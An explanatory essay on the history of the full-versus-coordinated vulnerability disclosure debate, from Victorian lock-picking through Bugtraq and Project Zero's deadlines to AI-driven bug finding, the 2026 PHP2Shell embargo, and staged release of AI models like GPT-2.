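# Full disclosure and coordinated disclosure: the security debate and its use in arguments about AI

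## The argument for publishing flaws openly, 1851 to 2007

In computer security, full disclosure means publishing the details of a flaw as early as possible, whether or not a fix exists. Coordinated disclosure, formerly called responsible disclosure, means privately telling whoever can fix the flaw, then publishing the details after a fix or an agreed deadline. Someone who finds a flaw can also keep it secret. Security researchers, software companies and their customers have argued over these choices since the early 1990s, as locksmiths did in the 1850s. People deciding whether to publish an AI model, a hazardous scientific result or a way round a chatbot's safety training now borrow many of the same arguments.

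Suppose a hospital lets patients read their test results on a website, and the web address of each result ends in a number. One patient mistypes the number and sees a stranger's results, because the site never checks who is asking. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner meant to prevent. An exploit is working code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability, such as a short program that runs through the numbers and saves every result. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, here by adding the check. The vendor is whoever can make that change, whether a company or a volunteer who maintains free software.

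If the patient posts what she found, every hospital with the same software can take its site down that afternoon, but every thief can also start copying data. If she tells only the vendor, most thieves won't learn of the flaw. But the vendor may do nothing, and a thief may have already found the flaw a year ago by making the same typing mistake. Much of the argument up to 2007 was about how likely vendors were to ignore private reports and how likely it was that thieves already knew about the flaws.

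### Hobbs and the English locks

Alfred Charles Hobbs came to London in 1851 to represent the American lock-makers Day & Newell at the Great Exhibition. Two English locks, one by Chubb and one by Bramah, were then reputed to be unpickable, as the historian David Churchill (2015) recounts in *The spectacle of security*. Hobbs told a party of scientific men in the Crystal Palace that English locks were all easy to pick, and opened a Chubb lock in front of them within minutes. When people who had not been there doubted the story, he invited the firm to watch him try to pick the Chubb lock on a strong-room door in Westminster. The firm sent nobody, but on 22 July eleven witnesses saw him open the lock in 25 minutes and relock it in seven.

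The Bramah lock took Hobbs longer to open. For decades the firm had displayed the padlock in its Piccadilly window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument to open it. Hobbs had thirty days, a room to himself and three arbitrators to ensure the trial was fair. He opened the lock after 51 hours of work spread over sixteen days. Bramah paid, but complained that nobody had watched him work and that he had screwed a fixed apparatus to the wood around the lock, which no burglar could do to an iron door without being discovered.

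In 1851, *The Times* worried that a taste for lock-picking would spread to people nobody wanted to become skilled at it, and some journalists declined to explain the method. The *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853) made the case for discussing lock-picking openly.

The treatise's title page names only an editor, Charles Tomlinson, who describes the book's origins in his preface. In August 1852 he was about to write an encyclopaedia article on locks, and he asked Edward Cowper, a professor at King's College London and one of the Bramah arbitrators, whether general readers should be told about the defects of English locks. Cowper thought they should, because this would give inventors a reason to fix them. He introduced Tomlinson to Hobbs, who handed over his materials. George Dodd drafted the book, Tomlinson revised and expanded it, and Hobbs annotated each sheet as it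 came from the printer. Hobbs was not a neutral annotator, because he had his own locks to promote.

Hobbs and Dodd called it a fallacy to fear, as many "well-meaning persons" did, that discussing how to defeat locks would teach people to be dishonest. Rogues, they wrote, "know already much more than we can teach them". They argued that if a lock is weaker than its buyers believe, dishonest people will probably be the first to exploit the weakness, so silence keeps only honest people from knowing about it. They compared the case with a recent exposure of how dairies adulterated London milk. Timid readers had worried that it would instruct milkmen, who already knew the methods. Hobbs and Dodd also thought public criticism would provoke inventors into making better locks.

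The milk comparison is weaker than it looks. Milkmen knew how to adulterate milk because they were the ones doing it. Burglars did not make locks, and Hobbs's method, which relied on feeling which parts of the mechanism resisted, seems to have been unfamiliar even to the English trade. Churchill finds that British experts had for decades thought two older methods were the only workable ones. Hobbs and his collaborators asserted, without evidence, that thieves knew the newer method before July 1851.

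A writer in *Fraser's Magazine* had made the opposite complaint in November 1852, and the treatise reprints it. Hobbs, the writer said, had "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it", or at least those with the tools and dexterity. The writer also noted that the *Encyclopædia Britannica* had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier, and thought it fortunate that very few people knew. The safe-maker George Price printed the same words in his 1856 treatise on locks and safes, but he himself was closer to Hobbs's view. He thought the trade would progress faster if competitors shared their expertise, according to The Victorian Web, and some bankers called his heavily illustrated book "The Burglars' Bible".

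The remark about the encyclopaedia supports both sides. Any burglar who wanted the method could have looked it up, which is Hobbs's point. But if hardly anyone had noticed the passage, most of those who learned the method may have learned it from that summer's newspaper coverage.

Thieves seem to have learned little. Churchill reports that Price made "numerous enquiries" and could not find one case of a thief picking a good modern lock. A decade later Price went through 36 recent safe-breakings and found lock-picking in two. The gang behind the South-Eastern Railway bullion robbery of 1855 got past Chubb locks with copied keys, and the Cornhill burglars of 1865 ignored the lock and hammered wedges into the frame of the safe. Locksmiths did respond to Hobbs. Chubb altered its design, and applications for lock patents surged in the 1850s, though a patent reform in 1852 must account for some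 of the rise. Churchill criticises the makers for being so preoccupied with picking, which burglars seldom attempted, that they neglected the safe around the lock.

### From CERT to Bugtraq

The lesson did so little damage partly because it was hard to apply. Few burglars had Hobbs's skill, or 51 hours to spend on a lock. Software lacks this protection, as the cryptographer Bruce Schneier pointed out in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001). Once someone has written an exploit, it can be copied for free and run by people who don't understand the flaw. The Victorian record is therefore a poor guide to what happens when someone publishes working attack code.

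In the early years of computing, people usually reported flaws privately. From 1988, users sent vulnerabilities to the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, which verified them, alerted the vendors and published the details only once a fix was available. According to Schneier, vendors felt no urgency because a flaw would not be published until they had fixed it, and many flaws stayed open for years. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public.

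Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list on 5 November 1993 as an alternative. Anyone could post, and at first the list had no moderator. A 1999 article published by USENIX, an association of computing professionals, describes it as a forum for "no-holds-barred discussion" of vulnerabilities. *From subversives to CEOs* (2022), by Matt Goerzen and Gabriella Coleman, reports that the first message in the archive, from a hacker named Peter Shipley, discussed a recent CERT advisory, and that a mathematician at the University of Florida thanked him for supplying what he wanted "without a bunch of legal noise". Supporters said that administrators could now check their own machines for weaknesses the underground already knew about. Opponents said that Bugtraq helped attackers and that pressing vendors in this way was close to extortion.

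CERT had its defenders on the list. Paul Vixie, writing there in April 1994, thought it did a good service whenever it reached vendors before everybody knew of a bug. In the sequence he described as typical, an attacker finds a hole and many others use it. Somebody honest notices and tells CERT, which tells the vendors, some of whom prepare a patch while others ignore the matter. CERT then announces that the hole exists, without details, and the remaining attackers learn about it and use it too. Although Vixie was defending CERT, he agreed with Bugtraq's supporters that attackers found holes first and that some vendors did nothing. He also described even a vague announcement bringing in more attackers, a point Bugtraq's supporters stressed less.

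### "Information anarchy"

By 2001 the critics could point to worms, programs that spread themselves from one vulnerable computer to the next. Scott Culp managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, which handled reports of flaws in the company's products. He named Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) and estimated their damage at billions of dollars. He used "information anarchy" to mean deliberately publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting vulnerabilities, regardless of how people might use them. Such instructions had circulated widely for every flaw these worms used. In some cases the worms' creators had copied the published exploit code exactly, including the file names.

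He then disputed the benefits that supporters claimed. He argued that administrators can install a patch without knowing how the flaw works, just as people can take aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. He also argued that publication did not frighten users into protecting themselves, since few had installed the patches when the worms struck, even though patches had been available for up to a year. In response to the claim that publication put pressure on vendors, he warned that if open discussion always led to attacks, vendors would "find other ways to protect their customers". He wanted people who found flaws to work privately with the vendor and, once a patch was ready, to publish which products were at risk, how serious the risk was, and what users should do, but not how to exploit the flaw.

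Culp's evidence that attackers copied published code is strong, but it does not show how many worms there would have been otherwise, and he conceded that skilled attackers would still write them. His chronology also limits what the examples can prove. If patches came out long before the worms, the damage happened in the patch gap, the time between a patch's release and its installation by users. Withholding exploit code might reduce that damage, but withholding news of a flaw until the vendor has a patch would not. The worms are therefore evidence against publishing too much detail, and have little to do with publishing too early.

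Schneier's reply, in November 2001, offered a way to compare secrecy with disclosure, using a graph of danger against time for a single vulnerability. Danger is low while nobody knows of the flaw. It rises as knowledge spreads, rises again when someone announces the flaw, and jumps by orders of magnitude when someone writes an automatic tool to exploit it. A patch reduces the danger, but never to zero, because many machines go unpatched. Schneier called the area under this curve the window of exposure. The aim is to make that area as small as possible over the life of the software. Supporters of secrecy try to keep the curve low, while supporters of disclosure accept a higher peak in the hope that danger will fall much earlier.

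No one had data to plot, so Schneier argued from history that vendors had ignored flaws until full disclosure became the norm, and now hurried to fix them. Culp had compared publication to yelling "fire" in a crowded cinema, and Schneier answered that there actually was a fire. But he conceded more than supporters of full disclosure usually remember. He favoured giving the vendor a few weeks' notice and then sticking to the date. He would not publish flaws in critical systems that nobody could easily repair, such as air traffic control, and he agreed with Culp that distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible and possibly criminal. He still insisted on publishing details, including demonstration code, because without them, he said, vendors dismissed a flaw as theoretical and nobody could verify that a patch worked.

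Others wanted no notice period at all. In July 2002 Len Rose and John Cartwright opened a new mailing list, Full-Disclosure. In the announcement, Rose complained that Bugtraq had drifted from its original commitment to immediate publication, and promised unmoderated discussion. (Symantec, a security company, bought Bugtraq the following month. People often connect the two events, but Cartwright wrote in the list's FAQ that the timing was a coincidence.) Simon Richter objected at once that a posting might appear at four in the morning in the vendor's time zone, while attackers were already building it into their tools. Cartwright replied that a favoured few often knew about a flaw while nearly everyone else was helpless, and that finders should inform "the people and the vendor simultaneously". He cited a recent flaw in the Apache web server, which attackers were reportedly exploiting well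 before patched packages appeared. Even without a fix, a warning would have let administrators decide for themselves what to do.

### Two premises

In January 2007 the website of *CSO*, a magazine for security executives, ran a set of essays on disclosure. Schneier's *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a "Damned Good Idea"* makes the argument for publishing most clearly. The case for secrecy, he wrote, assumes that attackers cannot discover vulnerabilities on their own and that companies will spend money fixing flaws nobody has heard of. He thought both assumptions were false. Vendors leave secret flaws unfixed for economic reasons, he argued, because a flaw mostly hurts the customer and the vendor sees it as a public-relations problem. Publishing the flaw makes that problem worse, which pushes the vendor to fix it.

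He needs both premises, because either failure would rescue secrecy. If attackers almost never hit on the same flaw, it can sit unpatched for years at little risk. If vendors patch promptly, a short silence costs little even when attackers are capable. A simple model shows how the two interact. Suppose attackers come upon a given flaw at a steady rate of r per year and the vendor takes T years to fix it. The chance that an attacker gets there first is 1 − e^(−rT). Put r at 0.1, purely for illustration. A vendor that takes three months then runs a risk of about 2.5 per cent, and one that takes five years runs a risk of about 39 per cent. (The model ignores attackers who knew already, and the patch gap.)

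Marcus Ranum, who had written the first commercial firewall, contributed the opposing essay, *The Vulnerability Disclosure Game* (2007). After more than ten years of disclosure, the rate of new vulnerabilities looked to him "pretty much a constant". He argued that the practice had produced a grey market in exploits and free advertising for the firms that found them. His complaint about motives has some force, and Schneier had made a milder version of it in 2001. His inference from a constant rate is weaker, because he gave no figures and the same rate could come from worse software or from more people searching more of it. He also acknowledged that Microsoft, Oracle and others had spent "huge amounts of money" on security, which is roughly what Schneier said public pressure was meant to achieve.

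David LeBlanc, a security specialist at Microsoft, thought both men at least partly wrong. His post, *Attackers, Vuln Finders and Exploits*, challenges each premise. He called hogwash the idea that once one person has found a flaw, everyone else will notice it "via telepathy". He granted that people sometimes make the same discovery at about the same time (his example was Newton and Laplace on the calculus, presumably meaning Leibniz), but said that more often they don't.

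Yet LeBlanc also believed that far more people were finding flaws in secret, to use or to sell, than were publishing them. The hacker Weld Pond had made much the same point in response to an earlier speech of Ranum's. He said that ending full disclosure would mean fewer vandals, but attackers able to find or buy their own vulnerabilities could roam for months undetected. Nobody in this debate denied that attackers find plenty of flaws without help. But Schneier's first premise supports his argument only if they also find the particular flaw a researcher is wondering whether to publish, which is called rediscovery. If the supply of flaws is huge and two searchers seldom find the same one, publishing a flaw gives attackers something new, and patching it takes little away from them.

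The 2007 essays contain no measurements of this. In 2004, Eric Rescorla had looked for evidence in the public record and found little sign that finding and fixing flaws was depleting the supply of them. Two studies in 2017 measured rediscovery more directly. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* examined a private stock of exploits and found that outsiders seldom came across the same flaws. Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris looked for duplicate reports in the records of widely used software and found that rediscovery was a good deal more common. The difference makes sense because exploits that survive in a private stock are likely to rest on flaws that are hard to find, while many people search a popular browser with similar tools. There is probably no single rate of rediscovery, and all of this work predates AI bug-finding, which had made rediscovery more common by 2026.

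The evidence about vendors is clearer, at least for the early years. In 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that exposed a weakness in how Windows NT protected its passwords. Goerzen and Coleman write that most of the security community called it a flaw, while Microsoft said it was "not a security flaw". Hackers continued to embarrass Microsoft publicly, and by 2002 Bill Gates had declared security the company's highest priority. Much of this history comes from interviews with the hackers, who have reason to like the story, but the company's statements are on record. Intel behaved similarly in 2001. The researcher Niels Ferguson withheld the details of a flaw in its video encryption system for fear of prosecution, and Schneier reported that Intel called the break theoretical and the system secure.

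LeBlanc answered that times had changed. He knew first-hand that Microsoft fixed flaws nobody outside had heard of, and he said it found many more internally than outsiders reported. He also cited OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers "just fix the bugs". But OpenBSD is a poor example for his case, since Goerzen and Coleman list it among the projects that had built full disclosure into their development. His own experience also fits his case poorly. The one time he went public without a fix, he did it because a vendor had told him that a whole class of flaw could not be exploited on Windows.

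Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and colleagues later tested the vendors' side of the argument with data on patch releases, and found that vendors did patch sooner once a flaw was public. In their work on attacks, they also found that attacks tended to surge after a patch was released for a previously secret flaw. Both results are consistent with LeBlanc being right about conscientious vendors and Schneier being right about what makes the others act. By 2007 Schneier himself accepted that giving vendors a head start was normal and sensible, but he said it "remains a good idea only as long as full disclosure is the threat".

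## Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines, 2000 to 2026

In 2007 Schneier held that researchers should give the vendor a head start but keep the option of publishing. The idea was already familiar, and researchers had begun writing it down as policy in 2000. A researcher calling himself Rain Forest Puppy circulated an early version, RFPolicy, which allowed the finder to publish if the vendor had not replied within five working days. In October 2000 CERT, which had previously waited for vendors to finish, announced that it would normally publish 45 days after receiving a report. An embargo is the period in which those told of a flaw agree to keep it secret.

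### Project Zero's ninety days

Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software, including its own. The team gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing its details. Google's researchers had previously let vendors choose the disclosure date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months and some never arrived, according to Google Project Zero's policy FAQ (2019). The team also had growing evidence that attackers were finding the same flaws.

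Project Zero has adjusted its 90-day rule several times. From February 2015, a vendor whose patch was nearly ready could get 14 more days. In 2020 Project Zero began withholding details for the full 90 days even when a patch came out early. In 2021 it moved to "90 + 30", under which it waited another 30 days to publish the details if the vendor patched within 90 days, so that users could install the patch. A vendor who missed the deadline got no extra time. Flaws that attackers were already using had a separate seven-day limit.

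By July 2025 Project Zero had recorded 2,131 flaws under the 90-day rule and had published 95 of them with no patch available, so it counted 95.5 per cent as fixed in time. One vendor had become 40 per cent faster at fixing flaws over seven years, and another had doubled the frequency of its security updates. Project Zero chose those examples itself, and vendors had other reasons to improve over the same years. It also acknowledged that some vendors prioritised its reports over other people's, which carried no deadline, so some of the faster fixes may have delayed others.

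Project Zero defended publishing the 95 unpatched flaws by arguing that its reports usually described one link in a longer attack. Completing the attack took a lot of skill, and anyone with that skill could find flaws of their own. This defence depends on exploits being hard to write, and AI has since made them much easier to write.

In July 2025 Project Zero began publishing a notice within about a week of each report, listing the vendor, product, filing date and deadline but no technical details. Tim Willis of the team wrote that the aim was to shorten a delay that comes before the ordinary patch gap. When a chip maker fixes its driver, for example, phone makers must build the fix into their own updates before anyone can install it. With an early notice, the phone makers know that a fix is on its way.

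In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), Schneier liked the extra pressure on vendors but feared that notices with no indication of severity would cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when people lose confidence in a competitor's product. A reader replied that half the flaws listed under the new policy were in Google's own products, which partly answers that complaint.

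### The arithmetic of an embargo

The earlier model of rediscovery also works for embargoes measured in days. Let r now be the chance that somebody else finds the flaw within a year. The chance of rediscovery during an embargo of T days is then

1 − (1 − r)^(T/365).

| Assumed yearly chance r | 90 days | 60 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 15% | 3.9% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
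| 50% | 15.7% | 10.8% | 5.5% |

The two lower values of r are roughly what the 2017 studies of rediscovery found. The 50 per cent value is a guess at the rate when many people run similar AI models over the same code. Cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 removes ten percentage points of risk at that rate, but only one at 6 per cent, which hardly seems enough to justify hurrying a vendor.

The formula leaves out the harm done when the deadline passes and the finder publishes an unpatched flaw. Suppose this does as much harm as one attacker finding the flaw. With r at 15 per cent, the shorter embargo reduces the risk by about 2.6 percentage points. It therefore does more harm than good if more than 2.6 per cent of flaws are published unpatched when the vendor would have fixed them by day 90. The real threshold is probably lower, because publication reveals the flaw to every attacker at once.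 But a short deadline may also make vendors work faster, as Project Zero believes it did.

The formula also assumes that r is constant, but r probably jumps whenever a better AI model comes out or someone gives a hint.

### More reports than patches

Anthropic runs its Claude models over open-source code and publishes a running count of the security flaws they find. By 2 November 2026 the models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, well over half of them without outside review. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reported flaws. As far as Anthropic knew, they had patched 629, about one in eight of those reported.

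The backlog doesn't prove that maintainers are slow, because some of the reports were only days old and some of the unchecked ones may be wrong. But it had already strained the deadlines. When Anthropic revised its policy in November, it disclosed that it had not published some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, although its own rules required it to. It gave the maintainers another 30 days, but a threat to publish loses much of its force when the finder lets the deadline pass.

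Flaws have also become harder to keep secret. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a maintainer of a web library for the OCaml programming language, posted a proposed fix for a flaw and within minutes saw strangers probing his server for it. He writes in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026) that his own AI agents could then find the exploit from a rough idea of the flaw.

### Two new policies

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero scrapped most of its disclosure rules. It will now publish each flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it, as Silvanovich explains in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026). The period starts at 90 days and falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Project Zero also dropped the 14-day grace period and the 30-day wait after a patch. It still makes exceptions for flaws that attackers are already using, flaws that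 are already public, vendors who ask for publication and, rarely, hardware. Project Zero was finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year, and negotiating over each one was becoming unmanageable.

Three days later, Anthropic published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days if they are of high or critical severity and 45 days otherwise, down from 90 days for all flaws. The full policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, is more flexible than Project Zero's. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. Anthropic will also agree a separate timetable for flaws that nobody can fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure or a technical standard, and it can move a deadline when a repair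 is exceptionally complex.

Both organisations shortened their deadlines because they think someone else is now more likely to find the same vulnerability. Anthropic reports more rediscovery but gives no rate, so nobody can yet say which row of the table applies.

Anthropic and Silvanovich disagree about what to do once a patch is out. Anthropic will usually hold back full technical details for 30 days so that users can install the patch. Silvanovich calls such a wait meaningless because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, and she thinks it gives users a false sense of secrecy. If a vendor released a patch 29 days after a flaw was reported, Anthropic would publish the full details around day 59, while Project Zero, from 2028, would publish them on day 30. Under Project Zero's current 90-day rule, however, users have 70 days to install a patch released on day 20,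 compared with the usual 30 under Anthropic's policy. The disagreement is about less capable attackers. A skilled team needs only the patch, but a full write-up may still help people who couldn't work out the flaw from the patch themselves, unless an AI model can do that for them.

They also disagree about severity. Silvanovich argues that it affects how much damage a flaw does, but not how likely attackers are to find it. The arithmetic partly supports her. A worse flaw does more harm both if attackers rediscover it and if it is published without a patch, so severity alone doesn't favour a longer or a shorter deadline. Anthropic's split makes more sense as a way to ration maintainers' time, since a project with forty reports has to choose which to fix first. In October, the maintainers of curl, a tool that programs use to transfer data, began sending reports of low and medium severity straight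 to their public tracker, so the flaws that get the longest embargo from Anthropic get none from curl. Bressers, in *Dear Open Source Developers* (2026), urged other projects to do something similar because they had more reports than they could handle.

Project Zero had consulted the vendors it most often reports flaws to. They worried mainly that an immediate cut to the deadline would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still learning to patch faster. They also warned that engineers would fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones, and that vendors who saw no hope of meeting a deadline might stop trying. In response, Project Zero phased in the cut, which addresses the first worry better than the others. Its experience with the 90-day rule suggests that the warning about priorities is justified.

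Red Hat, which builds its version of Linux from other people's open-source software, had objected to the hurry in October. Fox, in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (2026), wrote for the company that the speed of AI cannot override the need for a process run by people who trust one another. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del "Vulnpocalypse"* (2026) makes the same case in more detail, arguing that experts must still confirm each finding, judge its impact, write a reliable fix and advise the people who run the software. Red Hat had been more critical of embargoes earlier, when they took longer to fail. Its *The hidden costs of embargoes* (2015) complained that they shut out the open-source community and called for a more open process.

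### PHP2Shell

The programming language PHP runs about 70 per cent of websites. In 2024, while fixing a problem an outside audit had found, a PHP developer noticed signs of a deeper flaw in how the language handles running out of memory. Nobody could show that an attacker could use it, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Every proposed fix risked breaking something else, and the security team worked by consensus, so the work stalled and restarted for months, a delay the foundation called "a structural failure".

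On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on a server without logging in. Calif was auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted security models, and OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits the discovery to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day, and another firm, Wiz, sent further ways to attack it on 24 August. Three organisations had therefore reported the flaw within two weeks, after it had been in PHP for more than a decade. Calif and OpenAI were using the same company's models in the same programme, so their finds are weak evidence of independent rediscovery, while Wiz's is better evidence.

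From then on the repair was the foundation's top priority. Daubois writes in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (2026) that it touched 390 files. A developer proposed a fix on 25 September, and the final version was ready on 18 October. By then close to 100 vendors were observing the embargo, according to Nils Adermann, a member of the foundation's board. If each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 39 per cent. Moussouris, in *PHP2Shell* (2026), compared the case with a flaw in the internet's naming system whose disclosure she had helped Dan Kaminsky coordinate in 2008. The details of the 2008 flaw leaked 13 days after the patches came out, whereas those of the PHP flaw leaked before the patch.

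On 16 October one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a firm that distributes ready-built software, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says his team found the flaw that night by giving an AI model a basic prompt. Project Zero's early notices also name the product, and the firm had believed that such notices gave attackers nothing useful.

On 20 October the reference numbers for this flaw and a related one began circulating online. PHP's maintainers brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October, and Calif then posted a video of its exploit by mistake. At 07:41 on the 21st Chainguard published builds containing the fix, which it had received in confidence as a distributor. The foundation complained that any attacker could study the fix while everyone except Chainguard's users was still waiting for it.

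Barnes reports in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026) that Lorenc replied that several security vendors had confirmed attacks by the night of the 20th. Short also wrote in *DevOps'ish 332* (2026) that attackers had exploited the flaw before the patch. Adermann called Lorenc's claim false and said people had only been probing. The foundation's team found no working exploit in circulation before the release. Greig reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026) that the internet company Cloudflare did see attempts, and Daubois dates a Cloudflare report of early attacks to the morning of the 21st.

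So people were certainly trying, but none of these accounts names a victim from before the release. A day is too short to rule one out, since break-ins often take weeks to surface. Barnes thought that no embargo would last if probing were enough to end it, because somebody is always probing. By 30 October, Whittaker judged in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (2026) that a wave of mass hacks had largely been averted.

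On the day of the release, OpenAI proposed a process for handling future flaws of this size, which Zorz describes in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026). Maintainers would confirm and repair the flaw, then share the details with organisations that need a head start, and later with governments and more operators. After the patch, the same people would help users install it. They would reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaked, attackers began using it or the repair stalled. OpenAI did not specify how long an embargo should last. Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports this way because it has seen sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. In November, Space Rogue complained in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research. It's Marketing Bullshit* (2026) that a security company had broken yet another embargo by about six hours.

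PHP released the patch 71 days after Calif reported the flaw. A strict 30-day deadline would have expired on 10 September, 15 days before anyone proposed a fix, and a 60-day deadline on 10 October, eight days before the final version was ready. Under Anthropic's new policy, even the usual 14-day extension would have run out on 24 September, and only the exception for complex repairs would have kept the flaw secret until the patch was released. Project Zero's policy for 2028 has no such exception for software.

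Supporters of short deadlines can point to the two years before Calif's report, when the PHP project knew something was wrong but no outsider was waiting for an answer. They can also say that by October the flaw had become almost impossible to keep secret, since Chainguard needed only one hint to work it out. But in 2024 nobody had a working attack to report, so no disclosure deadline could have applied. And a threat to publish in September would have done little to speed up a team that was already working weekends.

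Supporters of coordination can say that the embargo held for ten weeks and gave distributors time to prepare, and that publishing on day 30 would have exposed a large part of the web when no fix was close to ready. They also have to explain why so much went wrong in the last two days. Even after the long embargo, the fix for PHP2Shell was incomplete. On 19 November PHP patched a critical flaw that fix had left, along with six others (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Publicity did not bring a quick patch for another PHP flaw either. That flaw became public two days after the October release, and PHP was still preparing the fix 27 days later (Arghire, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, 2026).

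## Publishing or withholding AI capabilities and hazardous knowledge, 2011 to 2026

In the disputes over Windows and PHP, somebody could always fix the flaw, however slowly. A scientist with a dangerous result may have nobody to report it to, because there is no flaw to fix. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for this wider problem in *Information Hazards* (2011), where he defined an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable somebody to cause it.

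Several of Bostrom's categories bear on publishing research. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. For example, knowing that a nuclear bomb works makes a rival more likely to build one. An attention hazard arises when someone points out the dangerous item among many already in print. The newspaper coverage of Hobbs may have been an attention hazard, since his method was already in the *Britannica*. An enemy hazard arises when an adversary learns something that makes it more dangerous.

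Bostrom also warned that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. But he catalogued the risks without estimating how common they are or weighing them against the benefits of knowledge, so his categories aren't enough to decide whether to publish a particular result.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run and modify it. OpenAI published the smallest version, with 124 million weights, and held back three larger ones. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abusive posts. OpenAI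 released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

OpenAI called this a staged release, which means releasing a model in steps, by size or by group of users, while watching its effects. It also used the phrase "an experiment in responsible disclosure", although no vendor was working on a patch. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It is harder to tell when society has adapted than when a patch is finished.

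*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how the critics also borrowed arguments from computer security. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one, he acknowledged the dangers but said that researchers needed access to the tools to guard against those dangers. Rowan Zellers and others at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to generate fake news, and published its code. They thought that attackers could easily build their own and that defenders needed something to study. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version in August 2019 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw.

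By the time OpenAI released the larger models, it had found "minimal evidence of misuse". It also cited what it had learned about beneficial uses and from outside partners. The finding on misuse is weak evidence for either side. The models may have been harmless, or the delay may have helped, and anyone who did misuse them had good reason to hide it. The delay can't have achieved much after August, because anyone could then download the students' version.

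A leak can also end a staged release early, as it can an embargo. In 2022, Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023).

### Who gains from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that both sides of the GPT-2 debate had taken their conclusions from software without checking whether the conditions were the same. They asked whether publishing a result increases or reduces deliberate misuse, and set aside the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and scientific progress.

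How much publication helps attackers depends mainly on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. They might get it from one another or discover it independently, a possibility that is also central to calculations about embargoes. Publication makes the most difference to attackers who are capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and its limits depend on what researchers publish. A scientific insight helps capable groups, code helps less skilled ones, and weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

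How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the danger, how many more people will work on a solution as a result, whether a good solution exists and how hard it is to spread.

Suppose 100 groups want to misuse a result. Ten could discover it alone, and sixty couldn't use it even after reading the paper. Publication would enable the other thirty to use it, raising the number of capable attackers from ten to forty. If they would all do equal harm, publication reduces the total harm only if it prompts defences that stop more than three-quarters of the attacks. More generally, if *a* groups would have the knowledge anyway and *b* more gain it from publication, the defences must stop more than *b*/(*a* + *b*) of the attacks. Publishing an easy tool increases *b*, while frequent rediscovery moves groups from *b* to *a*.

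Software does well on this test because attackers often find flaws for themselves, and a patch can remove a flaw completely and spread through automatic updates. Shevlane and Dafoe thought vendors could often write a patch within weeks. Other fields do worse. Scientists have no vaccine against some viruses, and a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed that someone with an ordinary key to a large building could work out the master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

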